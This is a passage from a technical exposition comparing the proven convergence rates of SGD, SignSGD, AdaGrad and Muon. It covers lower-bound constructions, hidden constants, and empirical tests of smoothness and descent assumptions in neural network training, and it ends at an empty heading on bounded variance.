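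### Comparing the two bounds in ℓ2

SignSGD's bound limits the ℓ1 norm of the gradient and SGD's limits the ℓ2 norm, so comparing them requires a conversion. Bernstein and colleagues use the density of a vector v with d entries:

φ(v) = ‖v‖₁² / (d‖v‖₂²)

The density φ is 1 if all entries have the same magnitude and 1/d if only one is nonzero. For (10, 0.1, 0.1) it is 0.35, close to the minimum of 1/3. When φ is 1, the ℓ1 norm is √d times the ℓ2 norm.

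After the conversion, the bound on the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient is 1/√N times

- 2L2Δ + σ² for SGD
- 2R₁L2(Δ + ½)² + 8R₂σ² for SignSGD

R₂ is the density of the noise divided by the density of the gradient, and R₁ is the square root of the curvature's density divided by the density of the gradient. If all three are fully dense, R₁ and R₂ are 1 and neither bound grows faster with the number of weights, d. If the gradient is dense and all the noise is in one entry, R₂ is 1/d and SignSGD's noise term nearly vanishes. If the gradient is sparse and the noise is dense, R₂ can be as large as d, which favours SGD. Bernstein and colleagues trust R₁ only when it is large and favours SGD, because their SGD bound is loose when curvature is sparse.

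Bernstein and colleagues illustrated a case that favours SignSGD with a bowl-shaped loss in 100 weights and noise of standard deviation 100 in the first gradient entry only. With a separately tuned learning rate for each method, SignSGD converged faster. They then measured the densities of the gradient and the noise on a real 20-layer image classifier by passing over the whole dataset at the start of each of 160 epochs. Both were dense throughout, and their densities rose and fell together. R₂ was therefore neither very large nor very small, which fits their finding that SignSGD trained about as fast as SGD. Gradients were also dense at the start of training on a range of other networks, but they had no efficient way to measure the density of the curvature.

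The conversion depends on a lower bound on the gradient's density that holds for all weights. Balles and colleagues object that no useful bound exists, even for simple bowl-shaped functions. If every weight but one is at its best value, only one entry of the gradient is nonzero and its density is 1/d. A bound might hold along the training path, but nobody has proved one. Without it, SGD is still optimal in the standard class.

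### Comparing them in ℓ1

The alternative is to measure both methods in ℓ1, and the comparison is easiest to follow without noise. Balles and colleagues show that gradient descent then reduces the gradient's ℓ2 norm to ε within 2L2Δ/ε² steps, and that SignSGD reduces its ℓ1 norm to ε within 2L∞Δ/ε² steps if each step is proportional to that ℓ1 norm.

The ℓ1 norm of a gradient can be √d times its ℓ2 norm. To guarantee an ℓ1 norm of ε, gradient descent must therefore reach an ℓ2 norm of ε/√d, which multiplies its bound by d and gives 2d·L2Δ/ε². SignSGD needs no change when the target is in ℓ2, because the ℓ2 norm is never larger than the ℓ1 norm. The two smoothness constants satisfy

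L2 ≤ L∞ ≤ d·L2

so SignSGD's bound is never worse than SGD's when the target is in ℓ1 and never better when it is in ℓ2.

For the quadratic ½(L₁w₁² + … + L_d w_d²), L2 is the largest of the curvatures Lᵢ and L∞ is their sum. The table gives the bounds for d = 10,000, in units of 2Δ/ε².

| Curvature | L2 | L∞ | Target in ℓ1: SGD | Target in ℓ1: SignSGD | Target in ℓ2: SGD | Target in ℓ2: SignSGD |
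|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every weight | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 in one weight, almost 0 in the rest | 1 | about 1 | 10,000 | about 1 | 1 | about 1 |

When the curvature is uniform, the methods tie in the ℓ1 norm and SGD is better by a factor of d in the ℓ2 norm. When all the curvature is in one weight, SignSGD is better by a factor of d in ℓ1 and the methods tie in ℓ2. Switching between ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes only the measure of success, not the loss or the updates.

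These are only upper bounds, and the factor of d may not reflect a real difference in speed. If the other 9,999 curvatures were exactly zero, a loss that is bounded below could not depend on those weights. The gradient would then have one nonzero entry, its ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms would be equal, and SGD would not be slower by a factor of d. For SGD to be slower, the other weights must affect the loss slightly, so that SGD has to move them but does so slowly because the steep weight limits its learning rate.

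Tao and colleagues tested such a case, a bowl with 5,000 weights, one with curvature 1,000 and the rest with curvature 1. Here L2 is 1,000 and L∞ is 5,999, so the ℓ1 bounds differ by a factor of 5,000 × 1,000/5,999, or about 830. SignSGD did better in their run because the steep weight limited SGD's learning rate. If the weights start between −1 and 1, gradient descent at its standard learning rate of 1/L2 = 0.001 shrinks each shallow weight by 0.1% per step and needs about 4,600 steps to bring them all within 0.01 of zero. SignSGD with a learning rate of 0.01 needs about 100. By that measure it is about 46 times faster, a much smaller advantage than the factor of 830 between the bounds.

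### Bounds that hide the number of weights

With noisy gradients, switching from an ℓ2 target to an ℓ1 target multiplies SGD's bound by d², because the bound grows as ε⁻⁴ and guaranteeing an ℓ1 norm of ε requires an ℓ2 norm of ε/√d. SignSGD's bound has no explicit factor of d, but it contains ‖σ‖₁² and L∞. If noise and curvature are both uniform, ‖σ‖₁² is d times σ² and L∞ is d times L2, so SignSGD's bound contains the same factor of d².

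The results for SignSGD with momentum show how easily the choice of norm can mislead. Jiang and colleagues prove that the ℓ1 norm of the gradient falls as T^(−1/4) if each weight has its own limits on curvature and noise, and as √d·T^(−1/4) under the standard ℓ2 assumptions. The first rate looks better by a factor of √d, but its constant contains that factor when curvature and noise are the same for every weight. The second rate improves on the d·T^(−1/4) of Sun and colleagues, which reduces the number of gradient evaluations from d⁴ε⁻⁴ to d²ε⁻⁴. SGD's ordinary bound also gives d²ε⁻⁴ after conversion to ℓ1, so under the ℓ2 assumptions momentum only brings SignSGD's bound level with SGD's.

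Jiang and colleagues argue that the √d factor is unavoidable under the ℓ2 assumptions, partly because the gradient's ℓ1 norm was close to √d times its ℓ2 norm in experiments on vision and language tasks. For such gradients, a bound of √d·T^(−1/4) on the ℓ1 norm and a bound of T^(−1/4) on the ℓ2 norm describe the same progress.

### When L∞ is small

The loss itself offers a comparison that does not depend on the target's norm. In Balles and colleagues' noiseless setting, one step of gradient descent is sure to lower the loss by ‖∇f‖₂²/(2L2), and one step of SignSGD by ‖∇f‖₁²/(2L∞). The ratio of the second to the first is

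φ(∇f) · d·L2/L∞

SignSGD has the better guarantee if the gradient is dense and L∞ is well below its maximum of d·L2. The ratio of SignSGD's guarantee to SGD's changes during training. In the 5,000-weight bowl, when every weight is at 1, the steep weight dominates the gradient and the ratio is only 6. Once that weight has reached its minimum, the gradient is dense and the ratio is about 830.

Balles and colleagues relate the size of L∞ to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how much each entry of the gradient changes when each weight moves. L2 is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction. For a bowl-shaped loss, L∞ is at most the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the share of the Hessian's total absolute size that lies on its diagonal. L∞ is therefore small if the largest eigenvalue is much larger than the average one and the Hessian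 is mostly diagonal, so that moving one weight has little effect on the slopes of the others.

The second condition has no counterpart for SGD. Suppose a quadratic loss in two weights has Hessian eigenvalues 100 and 1. If its steep direction lies along one weight axis, L2 is 100 and L∞ is 101, so d·L2/L∞ is almost 2. Rotating the loss by 45 degrees leaves L2 at 100 but raises L∞ to 200, so the ratio drops to 1. Gradient descent's path rotates with the loss, but SignSGD's does not, because its steps always lie along the diagonals of the weight axes.

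Balles and colleagues tested both conditions on small quadratic bowls in which every eigenvalue but one was 1. They varied the remaining eigenvalue and the bowl's rotation, and ran each method without noise for 100 steps at the learning rate its theory recommends. They then measured the ℓ2 distance to the minimum, which favours gradient descent. SignSGD ended closer to the minimum when one eigenvalue was far above the average and the bowl was roughly aligned with the weights. Gradient descent ended closer, often by a wide margin, when the eigenvalues were similar or the bowl was strongly rotated.

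## The proofs that SignSGD and Muon beat SGD

Proving that SGD is slower than SignSGD in the norms that suit SignSGD requires a lower bound for SGD in those norms. Jiang, Maladkar and Mokhtari (2024) proved such a bound in *Convergence Analysis of Adaptive Gradient Methods under Refined Smoothness and Noise Assumptions* and used it to prove AdaGrad's advantage over SGD. They presented the work in 2025 as *Provable Complexity Improvement of AdaGrad over SGD*. Tao, Yu and Zhang did the same for SignSGD at NeurIPS 2026, and Tao and colleagues did so for Muon in November 2026.

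The table gives the worst-case number of gradient evaluations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The entries for SGD are lower bounds, and those for the other optimisers are upper bounds.

| Method | Without noise | Added by noise |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGrad | ‖L‖₁Δ/ε² | ‖σ‖₁²‖L‖₁Δ/ε⁴ + ‖σ‖₁⁴/ε⁴ |
| SGD, same class | d‖L‖∞Δ/ε² | d(Σ σᵢ√Lᵢ)²Δ/ε⁴ |
| SignSGD | L∞Δ/ε² | ‖σ‖₁²L∞Δ/ε⁴ |
| SGD, same class | dL∞Δ/ε² | d‖σ‖₂²L∞Δ/ε⁴ |
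| Muon | LₒₚΔ/ε² | ‖σ‖₁²LₒₚΔ/ε⁴ |
| SGD and SGDM, same class | mLₒₚΔ/ε² | m²‖σ‖₂²LₒₚΔ/ε⁴ |

In the first four rows, σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise in gradient entry i, and the target is an ℓ1 norm of ε. L is the vector of curvature limits Lᵢ, one for each weight. In the last two rows, the target is a nuclear norm of ε, m is the smaller side of the weight matrix, Lₒₚ is the smoothness constant for steps measured in the operator norm, and σ is the vector of noise strengths in m directions.

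### AdaGrad against SGD

AdaGrad keeps a running sum bᵢ of the squares of each gradient entry:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + gᵢ², then wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηgᵢ/√bᵢ

Each weight therefore gets its own step size, whereas SGD needs one learning rate that is safe for the steepest weight.

Giving every weight its own curvature limit is not enough to prove a gap between the two methods. Jiang and colleagues show that if the target is in the ℓ2 norm and there is no noise, every deterministic method needs at least ‖L‖∞Δ/ε² gradients on some loss, and gradient descent never needs more than twice that. The loss used to prove the lower bound varies along only one weight, so differences between weights don't affect the bound.

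When the target is a small ℓ1 norm of the gradient, small slopes in many weights add up. The hard loss for SGD is a sum of d separate one-weight losses, each allowed to drop by Δ/d. On a straight ramp with slope e, SGD moves a weight by ηe per step, so the loss falls by ηe²T in T steps. That drop fits within Δ/d if e = √(Δ/(dηT)), and d such slopes add up to an ℓ1 norm of √(dΔ/(ηT)). A higher learning rate would leave a smaller slope, but above η = 2/‖L‖∞ SGD can bounce for ever between the two sides of the most sharply curved weight's valley. At that limit the ℓ1 norm is √(d‖L‖∞Δ/(2T)), so reaching ε takes on the order of d‖L‖∞Δ/ε² steps.

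Noise can also keep the slope in weight i at about σᵢ√(Lᵢη/2), which grows with the learning rate η. A smaller η reduces this slope, but a larger η works better on the ramps. Choosing η to best balance these effects gives the noise term in the table.

AdaGrad gains most when a single weight has nearly all the curvature and nearly all the noise. Then ‖L‖₁ is close to ‖L‖∞, and SGD needs d times as many evaluations in both terms. The gain in the noise term shrinks if the noisy weights are not the steep ones, because Σ σᵢ√Lᵢ is then small. Strong noise can also cancel this gain, because AdaGrad's bound has an extra term, ‖σ‖₁⁴/ε⁴. If ‖σ‖₁² is d times ‖L‖₁Δ, this term alone is as large as SGD's lower bound. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove the term.

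The rest of AdaGrad's bound is closer to tight. Without noise, no deterministic method can reach an ℓ1 target in fewer than ‖L‖₁Δ/ε² gradients, so AdaGrad is optimal there up to a logarithm. The logarithm is part of AdaGrad's true worst-case rate. In the hard case for AdaGrad, most stochastic gradients are zero and the others are all equal, so after M nonzero ones each weight has moved by η(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√M). These positions are known in advance, so the loss can be built to have the same slope at all of them.

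### SignSGD against SGD

Tao, Yu and Zhang limit the curvature only through L∞. Their upper bound for SignSGD is essentially the one derived earlier, with a batch size that grows with the length of the run. Their lower bounds for SignSGD and SGD are new.

The simplest form of the hard problem for SignSGD has one weight. As in the earlier SGD example, L = 100, Δ = 10, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the target is 0.1. The learning rate is 0.004. The loss has slope −0.2 at 0, 0.004, 0.008 and so on, over 6,250 intervals. Between these grid points the slope rises to zero at the midpoint and falls back to −0.2, so the loss drops by only 0.0004 per interval and by 2.5 in total, well within Δ. SignSGD moves by exactly 0.004 or not at all, so it only lands on grid points, where the slope is −0.2.

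With exact gradients, SignSGD would cross the grid in 6,250 steps, but the noise makes it much slower. At a grid point, the stochastic gradient is 0 with probability 96.2% and −5.2 with probability 3.8%, so its mean is −0.2 and its standard deviation is 1. The sign of zero is zero, so SignSGD with single examples does not move the weight on most steps. After 81,250 evaluations it has made 3,125 moves on average, and the chance that it has made more than 6,250 is below one half. The expected smallest slope over the whole run is therefore at least 0.1. Larger batches do not help, because a batch moves the weight at most once, however many of its examples have nonzero gradients.

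For d weights, the construction uses one such loss per weight and divides L∞ and Δ among them in proportion to each weight's noise. The slopes add up, and SignSGD needs at least ‖σ‖₁²L∞Δ/(128ε⁴) evaluations. The earlier upper bound was 128‖σ‖₁²L∞Δ/ε⁴, which is about 16,000 times larger, whatever the number of weights. This lower bound applies only to SignSGD, so some other method might do better on the same class.

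The hard loss for SGD again consists of ramps and valleys. For example, a valley with curvature 100 and sides of constant slope 0.1 has a round bottom between −0.001 and 0.001. The weight starts at 0.001, and the learning rate is 0.0002. The stochastic gradient is zero 99% of the time and about 101 times the true slope otherwise. Each nonzero gradient then moves the weight by 0.00202, across the round bottom to the other side. The weight never lands inside the bottom, so the slope is 0.1 at every step.

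In the AdaGrad comparison, SGD's penalty for noise depends on whether the noisy weights are also the steep ones. Here the class fixes only L∞, which is at most the sum of the curvature limits, so the hard loss can put the curvature wherever the noise is. SGD's noise term therefore depends only on how the noise is spread, and its ratio to SignSGD's is the noise concentration:

χ = d‖σ‖₂²/‖σ‖₁²

This is the reciprocal of the density φ of Bernstein and colleagues. The table works it out for three noise vectors with four entries.

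| Noise σ | ‖σ‖₁² | ‖σ‖₂² | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 36 | 12 | 1.33 |
| (10, 0, 0, 0) | 100 | 100 | 4 |

In all three cases, the claimed speedup of SignSGD in the noiseless term is d = 4. In the noise term, which dominates at small ε, the claimed speedup is χ, which is 1, 1.33 and 4 respectively. SignSGD therefore has no proven advantage in the noise term when the noise is evenly spread. Scaling the noise does not change χ, so (0.01, 0, 0, 0) also gives 4.

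The true advantage could be larger, because SGD's lower bound may not be tight. Converting SGD's ordinary ℓ2 guarantee to ℓ1 gives an upper bound whose noise term is d times that of the lower bound. So, up to constants, the worst-case advantage in the noise term lies between χ and dχ.

### Muon against SGD and SGDM

The Muon theorem applies to a loss that depends on one weight matrix with m rows and at least m columns. It assumes that the average of NNᵀ, where N is the matrix of gradient noise, does not exceed a fixed matrix Σ² in any direction. The list σ in the first table consists of the singular values of Σ, and χ is now m‖σ‖₂²/‖σ‖₁².

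Tao and colleagues find that Muon's advantage over both SGD and SGDM is a factor of m in the noiseless term and mχ in the noise term. For a matrix with four rows and the three noise lists above, the claimed speedups in the noise term are 4, 5.33 and 16. Unlike SignSGD's speedup, Muon's does not vanish when the noise is even.

The matrix sign of a diagonal matrix is the sign of each diagonal entry, so on a loss that depends only on the diagonal, Muon moves exactly as SignSGD does. Copying the hard SGD problem onto the diagonal would give Muon an advantage over SGD of only a factor of χ in the noise term. The extra factor of m comes from a new hard loss that also uses entries off the diagonal.

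The first part of the proof is gradient dilution. Suppose a loss depends on the average of 500 diagonal entries of a matrix, with slope 1 in that average. Its slope in each entry is then 1/500, and the nuclear norm of its gradient is 1. SGD moves each entry, and so the average, by η/500. Muon sets all 500 singular values of the gradient to one, so it moves the average by η. SGD cannot make up for this with a learning rate 500 times higher, because the class contains losses on which SGD makes no progress at any rate above 4/Lₒₚ.

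The second ingredient uses the noise to make SGD change direction. Tao and colleagues multiply the slope of the average by the signs of all the entries in the first column. The noise in that column is usually zero, but occasionally it is large enough to push one entry across zero, which reverses the slope. The variance limit allows this with probability about p = η²‖σ‖₂² per step.

The average therefore drifts one way for about 1/p steps, then back. Over T steps there are about Tp such stretches, which mostly cancel, so the net drift equals about √(T/p) steps in one direction. With slope u, each step covers about ηu/m, so the total distance is about (u/m)√T/‖σ‖₂. The learning rate cancels out because a higher one makes SGD move faster but also turn round more often. In units where LₒₚΔ = 1, the loss can keep a slope of u over a distance of about 1/u, so SGD is still on the slope after T steps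 if u⁴ is about m²‖σ‖₂²/T. Solving for T with u = ε gives the noise term in the table.

Momentum does not improve SGD's rate, but it makes the lower bound harder to prove. After a large noisy gradient, momentum would keep pushing the column entry past its intended position. The hard problem therefore returns exact gradients for about 1/(1 − β) steps after each large noisy gradient, until the extra momentum has decayed. The lower bound holds for every fixed η and β, and Tao and colleagues prove a matching upper bound for SGDM at β = 1/2. They conclude that Muon's proven advantage comes from the matrix sign rather than its momentum.

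### Why Muon cannot do better on this class

Muon's own bound could still be loose, which would make its advantage larger than claimed. To rule this out, Tao and colleagues prove a lower bound for SignSGD with momentum and extend it to Muon by putting the same example on the diagonal of a matrix. A few large noisy gradients can keep reversing the sign of a short momentum average but not a long one, so for long averages the proof uses a rotating gradient instead.

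This needs only three weights. One part of the gradient has a small constant size b and points along (1, 1, 1). The rest has size ζ, is perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), and turns steadily as the weights move along (1, 1, 1). Momentum averages the gradient over many turns, which nearly cancels the turning part. With β = 0.999 and a turn of 0.1 radians per step, for example, about 1% of it remains. If b is slightly larger than this remainder, all three momentum entries stay positive and SignSGD keeps subtracting η from every weight. The true gradient never gets shorter than ζ, but the loss falls only at the slow rate set by b, so the run can go on for a long time before the loss has fallen by the allowed amount. The only noise is in the first gradient, where it cancels the turning part with probability one half, which starts the average in the right direction.

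Tao and colleagues report that Hübler and colleagues (2026) and Zhang and Lin (2026) independently proved matching upper and lower bounds for Muon with momentum. Both papers describe the noise by a single number, s², which bounds the average squared nuclear norm of N. Their noise term, ms²LₒₚΔ/ε⁴, has an explicit factor of m that the term ‖σ‖₁²LₒₚΔ/ε⁴ lacks.

The two results are compatible because the single number allows noise that is harder to average out. Suppose each noise matrix has one nonzero singular value, s. If m of these matrices point in m different directions, their average has m singular values of s/m, so averaging has not reduced the nuclear norm, which is still s. If they all share one direction and have random signs, the nuclear norm of the average shrinks to about s/√m. The matrix Σ differs between these cases but s is the same, so a bound in terms of s has to allow for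 the worse one. The lower bounds in those two papers also need matrices that grow as ε shrinks, while the rotating gradient works for any matrix with at least three rows.

### The learning rate comes before the problem

All three lower bounds for SGD are of the weaker kind, in which the proof fixes the learning rate and then constructs a loss on which SGD is slow at that rate. None of them gives a single loss on which SGD is slow at every learning rate.

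SGD's failure on the valley from the SignSGD comparison depends on the learning rate. The valley was designed for a rate of 0.0002, at which SGD never reaches a slope below 0.1. At half that rate, the first nonzero gradient arrives after about 100 evaluations on average and moves the weight from 0.001 to −0.00001, almost exactly the bottom of the valley, where the slope is 0.001. SignSGD's failure on its own hard loss is just as sensitive to the rate. At 0.002 instead of 0.004, the first move ends halfway between two grid points, where the slope is zero.

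The comparison is at least fair, since the upper bounds for Muon and SignSGD also use one setting for the whole class, calculated from the smoothness constant, Δ, the noise and the length of the run. The theorems therefore compare optimisers that are not tuned to individual problems.

Without noise, SignSGD keeps its advantage over plain SGD even when SGD's learning rate is tuned. This can be shown with a single loss, in which one weight lies in a valley of curvature L whose sides have constant slope, and the others lie on ramps just too long for SGD to descend in T steps at a learning rate of 2/L. Smaller rates do not reach the end of the ramps either, and at larger rates the first weight jumps from one side of its valley to the other for ever. Every constant learning rate is therefore slow on this loss, and the factor of d remains, up to a constant. This argument does not carry over to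 the noise terms, because the valleys and grids that produce them depend on the learning rate η. Those terms dominate at small ε, and the theorems do not establish how large the gap is for a tuned SGD.

### Hidden constants

Tao and colleagues prove that the nuclear norm of Muon's gradient, averaged over the run, is at most

21 × [√(LₒₚΔ/T) + (‖σ‖₁²LₒₚΔ/T)^(1/4)]

The number of evaluations grows as the fourth power of the noise part, so the 21 becomes 21⁴, or about 194,000, in front of ‖σ‖₁²LₒₚΔ/ε⁴. The same paper's upper bound for SGD has a constant of 8 in front of m²‖σ‖₂²LₒₚΔ/ε⁴. SGD never needs more evaluations than its upper bound, so with these constants the proof can show that Muon needs fewer only if mχ exceeds 194,000/8, or about 24,000. For a matrix with 768 rows, χ would have to be above about 32.

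Most of the 21 comes from the start of the run, because the momentum begins as the first stochastic gradient and the noise in that gradient takes many steps to fade. As the run gets longer, this noise makes up a smaller share of the bound, and the constant approaches 5. Since 5⁴ is 625, the threshold for mχ then falls to about 78, which a matrix with 768 rows still meets when the noise is spread evenly. So the constants on Muon's side are not a serious objection for large matrices and very long runs. But the constant in SGD's lower bound is unspecified, so the theorem shows that the speedup scales as mχ but not how large it is.

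### How long the run must be

The lower bounds for SGD hold only when the run is long enough. In Tao, Yu and Zhang's comparison with SignSGD, the number of steps T must be at least a large constant times d³, where d is the number of weights. For a network with a hundred million weights, that is more than 10²⁴ steps.

The Muon theorem is less demanding because it depends on the side length of a matrix, not the number of weights. The nuclear norm of the starting gradient is at most √(2LₒₚΔ), so when v = ‖σ‖₂²/(LₒₚΔ) is 1, the noise is about as large as the starting gradient can be. In the comparison with SGD without momentum, the full rate applies once T exceeds both 4m and 16m²v, which is 9.4 million steps for m = 768 and v = 1. Before that point, the lower bound is even stronger, because SGD's gradient may not have fallen by more than a constant factor.

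For SGDM, the condition is that T is at least m and at least m⁴v. With m = 768, m⁴ is about 3.5 × 10¹¹. The smaller language models that Tao and colleagues trained saw 2.6 billion tokens each, which would be about 20,000 steps in batches of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A run of that length meets the condition only if v is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Doubling the batch size only halves v.

Tao and colleagues also prove a weaker bound for SGDM that holds for runs of any length. The table shows the bound's noise term when m = 768 and all constants are one. The target ε is given as a fraction of √(LₒₚΔ).

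| Target ε | Evaluations SGDM needs | Advantage of Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 to 1 | mv/ε⁴ | χ |
| 0.036 to 0.39 | mv/ε⁶ | χ/ε² |
| below 0.036 | m²v/ε⁴ | 768χ |

The full factor of mχ therefore applies only after the gradient has fallen to about 1/√m of its initial scale. For a target of 0.1, the proven advantage is 100χ. Early in training it is only χ, so there is no advantage if the noise is even. The noiseless term's factor of m applies as soon as T is at least m.

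Muon's guarantee is also uninformative in short runs. With v = 1 and even noise, its upper bound stays above the largest possible starting gradient for roughly the first two million steps.

### Fixed learning rates, large batches and long averages

The lower bounds for SGD, SignSGD and Muon assume a constant learning rate and momentum, whereas practitioners usually raise the learning rate at the start and lower it later. The grid argument for SignSGD needs a constant rate, because SignSGD's position then depends only on how many nonzero gradients it has received. If the rate changes, the position also depends on when it received them, so the loss cannot have the right slope at every position. Other losses may be hard under such schedules, but the theorems do not provide any.

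The SignSGD theorem of Tao, Yu and Zhang requires batches of about ‖σ‖₁²T/(L∞Δ) examples to get below the noise floor. With 10,000 weights, noise of 0.01 in each and L∞Δ = 1,000, that is 10T examples, so a run of 10,000 steps would use 100,000 examples per step. Their first result for Muon, which leaves out momentum, has the same restriction.

Like the SignSGD theorems with momentum, the later Muon theorem replaces large batches with averaging over more steps. It sets 1 − β to √(LₒₚΔ)/(‖σ‖₁√T), so the momentum averages about ‖σ‖₁√T/√(LₒₚΔ) gradients. For m = 768, v = 1 and even noise, that is about 3,900 gradients in a run of 20,000 steps. At β = 0.9, the same proof gives a bound with a noise floor of about 0.63‖σ‖₁, more than ten times the largest possible starting gradient in this example.

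## Whether neural networks satisfy the assumptions

The theorems that rank SignSGD and Muon above SGD assume that curvature and gradient noise stay within fixed limits. The theorems do not apply to a network that exceeds those limits, although their ranking of the optimisers may still be correct. Even if a network stays within them, the measured limits may be so large that a learning rate calculated from them is useless.

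### Curvature that rises to meet the learning rate

The proof for SGD assumes a fixed smoothness constant L and then requires a learning rate η of at most 1/L. On a quadratic loss with curvature a, each step with the exact gradient multiplies the distance from the minimum by |1 − ηa|, so the run diverges if a is above 2/η.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks with exact gradients and tracked the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. At all but very small learning rates η, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. They call this regime the edge of stability.

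One run trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 images at η = 0.01, where the threshold is 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, as they would on a quadratic loss that is too steep for the learning rate. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a quadratic the run would have diverged, but here the loss began falling again, rising on some steps but declining steadily over longer stretches. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate partway through a run, the sharpness began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold.

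The pattern held for convolutional networks, a Transformer trained on text, and gradient descent with momentum, although momentum shifts the threshold. The sharpness rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With small batches, the sharpness does not settle at a predictable value, though larger learning rates and smaller batches both keep it lower.

With exact gradients, the descent inequality, which is the central step of the proof, guarantees that a step lowers the loss by at least (η − Lη²/2)‖∇f‖². This bound is zero when the curvature limit L equals 2/η and negative when L is larger. So even a proof that limits the curvature only along the path of the run cannot guarantee progress at the edge of stability, where these networks make most of their progress.

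A smaller learning rate would restore the guarantee, but training would take many more steps. Cohen and colleagues followed a standard image classifier along the path that gradient descent takes with extremely small steps. The network's sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so a stable learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, where the sharpness would level off near 2/0.16 = 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps. The curvature that a run encounters therefore depends on its learning rate, so nobody can measure L first and then use it to set the learning rate.

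Theorists have since proved convergence at the edge for particular functions. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function on which gradient descent converges at the edge, and proves why the final sharpness is just below 2/η. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites another convergence proof from 2026. These results explain how gradient descent can converge at the edge, but they do not rank optimisers.

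### Curvature that grows with the gradient

Many simple losses have no finite smoothness constant L. The loss w⁴ has curvature 12w², which grows without limit. Gradient descent starting at w = 10 diverges at any learning rate above 0.005, but from w = 1 it is stable up to 0.5.

Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, (L0, L1)-smoothness, in 2020. It limits the curvature at each point to L0 + L1‖∇f‖, so the loss may curve more sharply where it is steeper. The function w⁴ satisfies it with L0 = 16 and L1 = 1, because its curvature, 12w², is never more than 16 + 4|w|³.

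The condition treats SGD and SignSGD differently. For one weight with slope g, the descent inequality limits the change in loss over one exact-gradient step to

- −ηg² + (η²g²/2)(L0 + L1|g|) for SGD
- −η|g| + (η²/2)(L0 + L1|g|) for SignSGD

SGD is guaranteed to make progress only if η is below 2/(L0 + L1|g|), so a single learning rate must be small enough for the largest gradient of the run. For SignSGD, the L1 term removes at most half of the progress if η is at most 1/L1, however large the gradient is. The lower bounds for SGD and gradient descent in *Provable Adaptivity of Adam under Non-uniform Smoothness* and in the paper by Wang and colleagues rely on this difference, which is why Adam can beat SGD on that class of functions.

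Whether networks satisfy the condition in a useful way is less clear. Shulgin fitted a layer-wise version, in which every layer has its own L0 and L1, to training runs of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. The fitted model followed the measured curvature better than a constant did, but this is weak evidence because a formula with two constants includes constant curvature as a special case. The large variation in curvature between layers and between types of weight matrix is more informative. A single constant for the whole network must be large enough for the layer with the highest curvature, which makes it far too pessimistic for the others. Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, similarly found that the Hessian of a Transformer moves towards a near-block-diagonal form during training, with large differences between blocks. Giving each matrix its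 own constant loses little when the blocks barely interact.

The weaker condition does not solve the problem at the edge of stability. In Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues' proof for gradient descent, the loss falls at every step. Cohen and colleagues point out that this does not happen at practical learning rates. The condition also allows high curvature where the gradient is large, but sharpness tends to rise as training proceeds. If the gradient is small when sharpness peaks, L0 must be almost as large as the peak, and the formula is little better than a fixed L.

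### Testing the inequalities during training

A proof's conclusion can still hold when one of its assumptions is false, if the inequality derived from that assumption holds throughout training. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) therefore measured the quantities that appear in the proofs. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the language models BERT and GPT-2, each with both SGDM and AdamW, after searching for good learning rates.

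To test smoothness, researchers computed the gradient of one batch at two consecutive sets of weights and divided the change in the gradient by the distance between the weights. This ratio stayed bounded in every run, so the results don't clearly rule out a finite smoothness constant L. But the ratio was often between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and it rose whenever the schedule lowered the learning rate, as it would at the edge of stability.

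They also tested the central claim of the descent argument, that steps point downhill. After each step, they drew a new batch and took the inner product of its gradient with the step. They used a new batch because the old one had helped to choose the step, which would bias the result. A negative value means that the loss was still falling in the direction of the step when the step ended. The average was negative on simple convex problems but positive for every network except GPT-2 trained on the Pile, a text dataset. It became positive there too after they shuffled the data.

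Tran and colleagues conclude that analyses based on the descent inequality do not describe practice. The measurement shows that practitioners run networks well outside the regime in which the curvature term is a small correction, but not that the descent inequality itself is false. In a bowl with curvature 150, for example, a step from w = 1 with η = 0.01 has length 1.5 and ends at −0.5, on the other side of the bottom. The loss drops from 75 to about 19, but at the end of the step it is rising in the step's direction, so the inner product is positive. On any quadratic, a positive value means that curvature has cancelled more than half of the drop that the initial slope predicts. Without noise, the condition η ≤ 1/L in the SGD proof rules this out. With noise, it can happen at smaller learning rates too, because random movement across a valley also reduces progress.

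The networks satisfied convexity less well. Proofs for convex losses, such as the original one for Adam, need the inner product of the gradient and the displacement from the solution to be at least as large as the gap between the current loss and the loss at the solution. Tran and colleagues measured the ratio of the first quantity to the second, which is at least 1 for a convex loss, using the final weights of an earlier run as the solution. A ratio of 0.1 makes the guarantee ten times weaker, but a negative ratio invalidates it. The ratio stayed above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.1 for BERT, but was negative for GPT-2 and ImageNet.

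One identity passed the test. Multiply each update Δ by a random number s, drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 1. Then, on average over s,

F(w + sΔ) − F(w) = ⟨∇F(w + sΔ), Δ⟩

The identity holds for losses with no limit on their curvature. In runs of GPT-2 with SGDM and AdamW, the running total of its right-hand side closely followed the actual change in loss. The identity can replace the descent inequality in a proof only if the optimiser randomly rescales every update, which practitioners do not do.

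### Bounded variance and heavy tails

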